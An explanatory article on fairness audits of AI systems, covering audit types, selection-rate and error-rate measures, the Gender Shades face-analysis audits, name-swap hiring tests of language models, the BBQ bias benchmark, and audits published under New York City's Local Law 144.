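# Fairness audits of deployed AI systems and benchmark datasets that miss cultural diversity

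## What is a fairness audit of a deployed system?

A fairness audit is a structured assessment of whether an AI system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people. The system might rank job applicants, match faces to passport photographs, transcribe speech or answer questions as a general chatbot. A post-deployment audit takes place after the system is in use on real people.

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an assessment of a named system against stated expectations, made by people outside the engineering process for the purpose of accountability. Much research that measures bias does not meet this definition. A study of a toy model that nobody uses is excluded, for example, though a widely used open-source model can stand in for similar commercial products. The practice is older than AI. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic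 Auditing and Social Justice*, trace it to field experiments that social scientists have used for decades to measure discrimination in housing and employment, often in collaboration with the affected communities.

### Who does the auditing

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2022) sorts audits by the auditor's ties to the company whose system is being examined. The company's own staff carry out a first-party (internal) audit, and a contractor carries out a second-party (commissioned) audit. A third-party (independent) audit is done by people with no contract with the company, such as journalists, academics, regulators or campaign groups. In 2018 it became public that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. A much-cited independent audit by ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, showed in 2016 that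 a tool for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

Internal teams can see much of the system but publish very little. In Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, Costanza-Chock said that second-party auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, and that third-party auditors publish but have the least access to the system.

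Labels such as "external" and "third-party" are used inconsistently. pymetrics, a company that sells candidate screening, funded a study co-written by its own employees and marketed it as a "third-party audit". Many researchers in the field objected in an open letter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external" for auditors hired by the organisation being audited, while Birhane and colleagues use it for auditors whom that organisation has not hired. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) use "second party" for a customer checking a supplier, such as a public agency testing a product it is buying. Asking who paid for an audit, who chose the tests and who controlled publication is usually more informative than relying on its label.

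### Why test after release

A developer who tests a model before release knows the model but has to guess at the conditions in which it will be used. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) point out that designers have an idealised view of their system, and that its behaviour in use can be very different. The people who encounter it may not resemble those in the test data, and users may put it to purposes that nobody planned.

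An audit's result also depends on the threshold, the score above which a person gets the job interview or the loan. The provider, who builds the model, often leaves that choice to the deployer, who uses it on people. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and a test that sets the threshold at the halfway mark finds that 48 of the top 100 are women, which is nearly even. An employer with few vacancies may interview only the top 20. If just 7 of those are women, they make up a much smaller share of the people selected than the test suggested.

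The outcome also depends on how people use the system's output. A recruiter might follow a tool's advice on men but second-guess it on women, so that even-handed recommendations lead to unequal interviews. A careful recruiter might instead correct a skewed list. Drift, which is change over time in a system, its users or its inputs, can also make an earlier test result inaccurate, even if the test was done correctly. The drawback of waiting until after release to test a system is that it may already have harmed someone.

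### The main measures

Most fairness audits of decisions consist mostly of calculating a few ratios and differences. Here, D = 1 when the system gives a person the favourable decision, Y = 1 when the person is actually qualified for it, and A is the person's group.

- Selection rate of group g: SR(g) = P(D = 1 | A = g), the share of the group that the system selects.
- Impact ratio of group g: SR(g) ÷ SR(m), where m is the most selected group.
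- Demographic parity difference between groups a and b: SR(a) − SR(b).
- Equal opportunity difference: TPR(a) − TPR(b). Here TPR(g) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = g), the true positive rate, is the share of the group's qualified members whom the system selects.
- Gap in error rates: FPR(a) − FPR(b), where FPR(g) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = g), the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified members whom the system selects by mistake. Auditors make the same subtraction for the false negative rate, 1 − TPR, which is the share of qualified members whom it wrongly rejects.

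Every input to a face or speech recogniser has a right answer, and the system isn't used to decide who is qualified, so the auditor compares the share of wrong answers in each group.

If a hiring tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The demographic parity difference is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. This tool is exactly at the threshold and would fall below it if it advanced one fewer woman.

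The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978 and which the government is now withdrawing. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines' approach to disparate impact conflicts with federal employment law, and federal hiring regulations dropped all reference to them from July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. By October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent its own proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The official agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Impact ratios can still be calculated without the guidelines, and New York City's hiring law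 still requires employers to publish them.

Ratios and differences can give opposite impressions of the same result. If a tool advances 4 of 100 men and 2 of 100 women, its impact ratio is 0.5, which looks severe, but its demographic parity difference is 2 percentage points, which looks minor. Fairness measures conflict more deeply once the auditor considers who was qualified. The table compares three imaginary tools, each of which assesses 100 men and 100 women.

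| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced: men, women | 50, 40 | 50, 40 | 50, 50 |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Qualified men advanced | 50 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Qualified women advanced | 40 of 40 | 30 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0 | 30 points | 40 points |
| Unqualified men advanced | 0 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Unqualified women advanced | 0 of 60 | 10 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

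Tools A and B have the same impact ratio, but A makes no errors, while B rejects two in five qualified women. Tool C has a perfect impact ratio, but its choices among women are no better than a coin toss. No adjustment to A would satisfy every measure at once. To equalize its selection rates, the employer would have to advance unqualified women, reject qualified men, or both, and any of these would create a gap in error rates. When two groups actually differ in the share who qualify, someone has to choose which measure to equalize.

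All of this assumes that Y is known, but in hiring it rarely is, because employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed. If an employer uses past performance ratings as the ground truth (the answers the test treats as correct), any prejudice in those ratings carries over into the equal opportunity difference.

With only 100 people in each group, the 10-point gap in the example could also be due to chance, since a standard 95% confidence interval around it runs from about 4 points in women's favour to 24 points in men's. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors who compare a single number with a fixed threshold raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones, and proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size. Ferrara also describes a problem that auditors can't detect from selection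 rates, in which a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. The two biases cancel in the group's overall rate, but individuals still face different rules.

### Decisions, service and portrayal

The measures above best fit unequal decisions, where a system hands out something scarce or valuable and some groups get less of it. Unequal quality of service is a different problem. If a speech recogniser mishears one accent twice as often as another, the product works worse for some users, but the others don't gain at their expense. Auditors can overlook this for a long time if they report only averages. Raji and colleagues (2022) recount that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face-recognition products for years without measuring demographic differences, and started measuring them only after Gender Shades, an outside audit of face-analysis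 products. Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

A system can also produce stereotyped or demeaning output without denying anyone a service. For example, an image generator might draw every cleaner as a member of one ethnic group. The auditor has no favourable outcome to count in such cases, so needs people to judge what is demeaning, and they may disagree. A general chatbot can fail in all these ways. It can rank one caste's CVs lower, answer worse in Tamil than in English, and repeat a slur.

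### Benchmarks and usage data

An auditor's evidence comes from either an external benchmark or usage data. An external benchmark is a fixed test dataset with set answers, assembled independently of the system's users. Usage data are records of what a deployed system received and returned in real use.

Benchmarks are attractive because the answers are known and the test is repeatable. An auditor can run several rival products on the same photographs and include enough people from a small group for reliable statistics, all without the provider's cooperation. Lack of access to a model's internals may reduce the accuracy of fairness gap estimates less than one would expect. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits of 1,650 small classifiers, giving the auditor between 4 and 100 queries per estimate and varying its access to the model's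 internals. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than greater access did. The classifiers were tiny and trained on synthetic data with five inputs, so the finding is at most suggestive for a commercial chatbot.

An auditor cannot learn from a benchmark how a system treats the people it is used on, at the deployer's threshold and with the deployer's staff in the loop. Benchmark results also hold only for the groups and situations that the dataset's makers included. A dataset that looks balanced on one attribute can be skewed on another that nobody checked. Raji and colleagues noted in 2020 that CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, had a fairly even split between women and men, at 58% to 42%, but that 78% of the faces belonged to people aged 45 or under.

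Unlike benchmarks, usage data record real applicants, queries and outcomes, and only they can establish that a deployer's system selected fewer women last year. But the records often omit each person's group, which an audit needs. They seldom contain the right answer, as with the rejected applicant above, and they leave out everyone who gave up on the product or never applied. The company controls the data, and privacy law and trade secrecy restrict access to them. An independent auditor can usually buy or borrow a benchmark, but has to ask the company for usage data, sue it or recruit its users.

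### What "culture" covers

In an audit, culture means the language, norms, knowledge and social divisions that a group of people share. It includes religion, caste and region. Culture does not always follow national borders, since Tamil speakers live in India, Sri Lanka and Singapore, and a single Indian city contains many faiths and castes.

Sex and age are comparatively easy to record because employers and governments already collect them, in a few standard categories that most people will fill in on a form. Most cultural divisions have no such standard categories, and the categories that do exist can hide them. New York's hiring rule counts only sex and race or ethnicity, so it would place a Dalit and a Brahmin applicant, from the bottom and the top of the Hindu caste order, in the same "Asian" row. A single category may also not fit someone who speaks three languages or practises a religion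 a little, and a regional origin that affects how people are treated in Lagos may not matter in London. People with the most to fear from discrimination have good reason not to disclose their caste or faith, and an auditor who guesses from surnames or accents will get some of them wrong. Norms are harder still to record because they are habits of conduct rather than personal attributes.

Small sample sizes also make it hard to audit combinations of characteristics. Two sexes and seven ethnic categories make 14 groups. Dividing these further by five religions and four home languages makes 280, so an employer with 2,800 applicants would have an average of ten per group, far too few for the measures above to be meaningful.

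### The internal audit framework of 2020

Much current practice inside companies derives from the framework in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by Raji and colleagues. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. They borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where auditors expect a written record of every design decision. They illustrated the procedure with an imaginary consultancy and two clients, one that wants a tool to screen families for child abuse and one that wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the sitter smiles.

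The audit starts with scoping, in which the auditors establish what the product is for and which principles the company has promised to uphold. They do little with the system itself at this stage. They write an ethical review of the intended use, with domain experts and members of marginalised groups taking part, and a social impact assessment of who might be harmed and how badly.

In the next stage, mapping, the auditors chart who built what, interview the engineers and begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a safety engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and ranking them. For the screening tool, a false alarm may separate a family, and a missed case may lead to a child's death. The booth's harms are less obvious, but it would exclude some people, including autistic people and those whose culture has different norms about how formal a smile should be.

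In the next stage, artifact collection, the auditors gather the documents that the engineers should have produced and check them against a list. The two most important are the datasheet, which records how a dataset was created and what it contains, and the model card, which states a model's intended use and how it performs for different groups. Documents are often missing, in which case the auditors can write them or require the product team to do so.

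After listing possible failures, the auditors test the system with inputs chosen to provoke them, such as faces with unusual expressions or invented family profiles that differ in race or income. They rate each risk by combining the failure's likelihood and severity. Raji and colleagues recommend the same kind of testing for products already on the market.

In the last stage, reflection, auditors and engineers compare the results with the expectations set during scoping and agree on a plan. The booth's makers might retrain the detector on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer asks for it. The screening project might stall or end. A design history file holds all the paperwork, and the leadership receives a summary report.

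This procedure is meant for company employees to use before launch, and its inventors conceded that internal auditors have an interest in the product they examine. Two years later, in *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues described the problem more bluntly, citing Google's dismissal of internal researchers whose criticism of large language models it had blocked from publication. The procedure also depends on people imagining possible failures at the mapping stage. If nobody involved knows that people smile differently elsewhere, they won't list or test for the failure this could cause. The framework also sets no threshold for an acceptable gap between groups, though Raji and colleagues hoped that the field would one day set tolerances as safety engineers do.

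## How do outsiders audit a system with a benchmark?

An outside auditor cannot interview the company's engineers or read its design history, and can seldom get usage data, which often don't record people's groups anyway. A benchmark lets the auditor test the system without any of these. It also lets the auditor compare vendors, whose customers may differ too much for error rates in ordinary use to show which product is better.

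Many vendors sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send inputs and receive results. An auditor can open an account and use the API as any developer would. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) took this route in *Actionable Auditing*. They noted that auditors who probe a finished app in ways its makers never advertised may breach its terms of service or US computer-crime law. However, an audit through an API tests only a component, without the threshold and staff checks of the business that builds an app on it.

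### The procedure

A typical benchmark audit has five steps.

1. The auditor chooses which groups to compare. The results can't reveal a gap between groups that the auditor never separated.
2. The auditor collects examples from each group and labels each one with the group and the right answer. The groups need not match their shares of the population. If 2% of a product's users are dark-skinned women, making them a quarter of the test gives a much more reliable error rate for them.
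3. The auditor sends the same examples to every vendor's product and stores the responses, preferably within a few weeks, since vendors can change a model without notice.
4. The auditor calculates error rates for each group, and for combinations of groups, instead of a single average. This is disaggregation.
5. The auditor publishes the results, ideally naming the vendors and giving them time to respond beforehand.

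### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software that labels a photographed face as male or female. It first examined the face benchmarks that researchers already used. The US government had designed one of them, IJB-A, to be geographically diverse, but about 80% of its 500 people had lighter skin, and only 22 were darker-skinned women.

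Buolamwini and Gebru built their own benchmark, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. They used politicians because politicians' identities are public and government websites offer their portraits under permissive licences. They chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden), whose parliaments have many women and whose populations are mostly at opposite ends of the skin colour range. The finished set was 21% darker-skinned women, 25% darker-skinned men, 23% lighter-skinned women and 30% lighter-skinned men.

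They sorted the faces by skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and because skin colour varies widely within a single category. Three annotators, including the two researchers, labelled each photograph on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale that dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk, and a dermatologist made the final decision. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker, so a labelling mistake of one step usually wouldn't change a face's group. The scale is coarse for most people, since three of its six types can apply to people seen as white. The sex labels were based on names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance, and had only two values because the products used only two.

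In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese vendor. The table gives the percentage of faces each product mislabelled.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
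| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's product was 94% accurate overall, but it mislabelled about 56 of some 270 darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women accounted for 61% to 72% of each product's errors. An auditor who compared only lighter with darker faces would have misjudged Face++, because it did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men.

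The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the photographs were consistent and the parliament included people of both skin groups. Microsoft's product mislabelled 24% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. This largely rules out sharpness as the explanation, although the South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women. The cause of the errors is less certain. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or styles of gender presentation that were missing from the vendors' training data. If so, the audit partly measured the effect of culture, which skin-type labels can't separate from the effect of skin colour.

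The choice of countries also limited what the audit could find. Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ to see whether software developed in Asia or the West works better on faces from its own region, as earlier research on face recognition suggested, but the benchmark included no Asian countries. Other researchers have since rerun the test on Indian faces.

### Testing the vendors again

Raji and Buolamwini class Gender Shades as a third-party audit, although its co-author Gebru worked at Microsoft's research arm. The auditors disclosed their results much as security researchers disclose software flaws. In December 2017 they sent the companies a version of the paper that named no vendor, and in February 2018 they published the names. IBM released a new version of its product in 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs in about 190.

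In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups had shrunk from 21 points to 2 at Microsoft, from 34 to 4 at Face++ and from 34 to 17 at IBM. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered. Both labelled every lighter-skinned man correctly, but Amazon's mislabelled 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 23%.

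The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that naming vendors works. Nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's products in 2017, so those products might have been improving too. A commentary in Communications of the ACM drew the narrower conclusion that vendors can reduce such gaps, whatever prompted these three to do so. The vendors might also have tuned their products to this test. They didn't have the photographs, but the paper gave enough detail for them to collect the same ones.

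IBM made its own copy of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, where the auditors found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. A company can publish a much lower error rate for the same product by leaving out low-confidence answers.

*Saving Face* (2020), a later audit by several of the same researchers, tested commercial products on more than one face-analysis task using CelebSET, a new benchmark of celebrity photographs. Vendors had improved mainly at labelling sex, the task that the earlier audit had publicised, and seem not to have looked hard for similar failures.

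The repairs also had a downside for other people. IBM assembled a dataset, Diversity in Faces, to address the weaknesses that Gender Shades had exposed. It took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

### Same application, different name

Outside auditors of language models can write their test cases instead of collecting photographs. In a correspondence experiment, they submit job applications that are identical except for a name or a similar cue. The auditors don't have to decide who deserves the job, because applications that differ only in that cue should get the same answer.

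*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) traces the method to two American field experiments. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Those with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. In a 2022 study, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

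Gao and colleagues told 14 language models to act as hiring managers. For each of about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, they created four pairs of candidates, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. The models saw basic details of the job and one candidate's profile at a time, and were told to answer yes or no.

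Only pairs with two different answers reveal anything about the effect of the name. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, the white candidate alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black candidate alone in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. If names made no difference, these 1,396 pairs should split roughly evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

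(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

A value above 6.6 would be significant at the 1% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results were no longer significant after Gao and colleagues corrected for the number of models tested. They describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their evidence for the older generation comes from a single model.

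Other experiments have had conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one in which models' advice most disadvantaged names associated with Black women, and another, with 750,000 prompts, in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names. It also describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the names in hiring, lending and medical triage cases. None of the 36 comparisons they had specified in advance remained significant after correction. Whether they told the model to rate applicants or to rank them mattered about as much as the applicants' demographics.

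The wording of the job advertisement can also change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that models favoured non-white candidates when a posting used inclusive language and marked them down when it used coded language about cultural fit. The coded language may also discourage people from applying, which an auditor can't detect by counting callbacks.

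Most of these tests give a general model a prompt that researchers wrote, so an employer's actual hiring tool may behave differently. They also work only where names signal the group being studied. A list of typically Black and white American names is useless for detecting caste bias. An auditor in Chennai would first have to establish which names people there associate with which castes, and many names might not signal any.

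### Scoring stereotypes with BBQ

Auditors can also test a system for stereotypes by asking it a set of questions. *BBQ* (2021), the Bias Benchmark for QA (question answering), consists of hand-written multiple-choice questions about nine social dimensions that matter in the English-speaking United States. These are age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation.

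One item covers the stereotype that girls are bad at maths. In simplified form, the ambiguous version mentions a girl and a boy, and the question is which of them is bad at maths. The options are the girl, the boy and "can't tell", which is correct because the text doesn't settle the matter. The unambiguous version adds a sentence that makes the answer clear. When the answer is the boy, the auditor learns whether the model follows the stereotype against the evidence. In other versions the question is who is good at maths, so that a model that always names the girl isn't mistaken for one that follows the stereotype.

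The bias score counts how often an answer fits the stereotype, ignoring every "can't tell":

- On unambiguous questions, score = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers except "can't tell") − 1.
- On ambiguous questions, the auditor applies the same formula and multiplies the result by (1 − accuracy), because a model that correctly answers "can't tell" has few chances to stereotype anyone.

Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means a lean towards the stereotype, a negative score means a lean against it, and zero means no lean either way. Researchers still use this scoring, sometimes multiplied by 100, as in *MASCRDM* (2026), which describes a system for detecting compliance risks during language model training.

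Suppose a model correctly answers "can't tell" to 80 of 100 ambiguous questions, and 15 of its other 20 answers fit the stereotype. Its accuracy is 0.8, and its bias score is 0.2 × (2 × 15/20 − 1) = 0.1. A second model never answers "can't tell", and 55 of its 100 answers fit the stereotype. Its accuracy is 0, and its bias score is 1 × (2 × 55/100 − 1), which is also 0.1. The first model is usually right but strongly favors the stereotype when it guesses, while the second always guesses but favors the stereotype only slightly. An auditor who reports the bias score without the accuracy would make them look the same.

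On unambiguous questions, the correct answer fits the stereotype half the time, so a perfect model scores 0. If a model answers 100 of them and makes ten mistakes that all fit the stereotype, it gives 60 stereotyped answers instead of 50 and scores 0.2.

A model that scores well on BBQ, a multiple-choice bias benchmark, may still show bias in ordinary conversation. *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* (Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky, 2024) points out that Anthropic used BBQ to evaluate its Claude 3 models, and that a model's multiple-choice answers do not necessarily predict what it writes freely. Multiple choice also misses harmful phrasing, such as in how a model refers to disabled people.

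A model could get a bias score of 0 on BBQ, meaning no measured bias, and still repeat insults about Dalits that the benchmark's American questions don't cover. The BBQ paper warns against using the benchmark to judge bias in other cultures, and researchers elsewhere have written local versions such as *PakBBQ* (2025).

### The same few datasets

Fairness research relies heavily on a few datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness datasets*, reviewed 558 research articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and documented 226 datasets. Researchers had used more than 100 of these only once, but 118 articles used Adult, 81 used COMPAS (which concerns the reoffending tool that ProPublica investigated), and 35 used German Credit.

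The three popular datasets have serious faults. Adult consists of answers to a US government survey from March 1994, and its task, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, has little practical use. Many researchers have used German Credit to compare men with women, although its documentation shows that nobody can reliably recover a person's sex from the data. Fabris and colleagues doubt that any of the three is suitable as a general test of fairness.

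Researchers mostly use these datasets to develop methods for making models fairer, rather than to audit products, but the choice of dataset still affects which methods appear to work. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) gathered 44 datasets and applied seven such methods to 136 combinations of dataset and group. No method was consistently best, and the rankings changed considerably between combinations. A company that picks a method because it did well on the Adult dataset therefore has little reason to expect the same result on its own customers. Nearly 60% of the datasets came from the United States, even though the collection was deliberately broad.

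### The case for shared benchmarks

Despite these faults, a shared benchmark lets outsiders run audits that would otherwise be very hard. Raji and Buolamwini used the same 1,270 photographs and labels as the first audit, so they could show that three products had improved. The photographs came from public websites, and the auditors needed only the access an ordinary customer has. A company that disputes a result can run the test itself, and IBM's attempt to do so showed exactly where its method differed.

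A comparison between named products is also easy for the public to understand. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. IBM left the face-recognition market in June 2020, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to police, at least for a time. These decisions came during mass protests over racial justice, so the audit was at most one cause among several.

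Wang and colleagues argue that many complaints about fairness benchmarks are really about leaderboards, which rank models by a single score. When that score averages different harms, a model can offset worse results on one harm with better results on another, and developers have an incentive to raise the score. They propose suites of separate benchmarks with no overall winner. For example, if a university wants a model to help award scholarships, one benchmark could test whether the model considers race and another could test how it treats women. The university would then decide which results matter, since a scholarship meant to increase diversity requires different behaviour from one that must by law be race-blind.

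Wang and colleagues also criticise the common assumption that a fair model treats every group identically. Software that labels a person as a gorilla makes the same technical error whoever is in the picture, but the insult is far worse for a Black person because of the history behind it. An auditor who only counts errors would weigh the two cases equally.

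## What do audits of real hiring decisions find, and what do they hide?

Most audits based on usage data stay private, but hiring is a partial exception. Since July 2023, New York City has required some employers to publish their audits. Pymetrics, the candidate-screening company that marketed a study it had funded as a "third-party audit", gave independent researchers the records of about 4.2 million applications.

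### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

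Many tools fall outside the law. According to AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), an unofficial copy of the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer who gives the score and the interview equal weight is exempt. Software that searches a CV database or invites people to apply is also exempt, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. A tool could therefore keep a group from hearing about a vacancy, and no one would have to audit the tool.

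For a tool that advances or rejects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample, even if the employer interviews only the top 5%. The auditor must also state how many people these calculations leave out because their sex or race is unknown. The law sets no pass mark and, according to DCWP's guidance, requires no action after a bad result, although anti-discrimination law still applies.

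New York City's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, the rule that sets out these calculations, gives two worked examples, one of which involves an employer using a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Religion, class or first language might well affect such a score, but the auditor compares only sexes and US racial categories. Three of the 12 Asian women score above the median, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 would still let the employer keep using the tool.

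The other example contains a mistake. One table shows the tool selecting 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, but the next, which divides the same applicants by sex, shows it selecting 172 of 395. The impact ratio is 0.97 with the first figures and 0.84 with the second.

New York City's rules give auditors a lot of freedom in choosing data. Under *§ 5-302 Data Requirements*, auditors must normally use "historical data", meaning data from actual use of the tool, but they can pool the records of several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution, so an employer with 500 applicants could rely on an audit of 100,000 people. Under DCWP's guidance, the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of job.

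If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use "test data", meaning any data that didn't come from real use. DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance or for test data. It also suggests test data to employers that don't collect demographic information, and auditors aren't allowed to guess people's race or sex. An employer may therefore be able to avoid an audit of its real decisions by never asking applicants about race.

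An auditor may also omit a group from the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer must still publish the group's size and selection rate, so readers could calculate the ratio themselves. But in an audit of 50,000 people, a group of 900 could be missing from the figures that most readers look at.

### What employers have published

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. The team came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities. The city appeared to keep no public register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one. The team found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of position.

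Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although more than 98% use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. But an employer that expects a bad result has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt, so the published audits may not be typical.

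Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell what the other 9% had used. Job applicants can learn nothing about the tools from the results of two of the audits. In one, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. In the other, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

Audits based on historical data were often hard to interpret too. JetBlue, Pfizer and the retailer Burlington each posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and many of the figures were identical. Pooling data across employers may explain this, but readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. For 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify which job the audit covered.

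Just over half of the audits (53%) reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. A full audit reports 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial categories and 14 combinations, so it can easily include a low one even if low ratios are rare. An earlier study of 13 reports, summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, found that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of full audits would contain at least one. In the larger collection, every low ratio involved race, alone or combined with sex.

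In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1. This should be impossible when each group is compared with the group with the highest selection rate, as the law requires. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Some companies nevertheless described their results confidently. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor issued "passed" verdicts even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

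### Applicants whose group is unknown

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Several audits lacked this information for more than half of their applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x people have no recorded group. The group's true selection rate, SR, must satisfy

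s ÷ (n + x) ≤ SR ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

This group's selection rate would be lowest if all the missing people belonged to it and the tool had rejected them all, and highest if they all belonged to it and the tool had selected them all. Dividing these two limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

The city's worked example with the inconsistent Hispanic figures shows how wide this range can be. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the published impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The example also has 250 people of unknown sex or race. If none of them had a recorded race, the selection rate for Black applicants could be from 170 ÷ 640 to 420 ÷ 640, or 27% to 66%. Compared with the white rate of 52%, that gives a ratio between 0.51 and 1.27. If just 22 of the 250 were rejected Black applicants,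 the ratio would fall below 0.8, which would change the conclusion.

Across the audits that disclosed how many people had missing demographic data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, including those already below it. This figure assumes the worst case for each group separately, and those cases can't all be true at once, because the same people can't all be Black and all be Asian. When Gerchick and colleagues instead divided these people among the groups in the same proportions as the applicants whose demographics were known, the figure fell to 28%. That assumption could also be wrong, since people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race.

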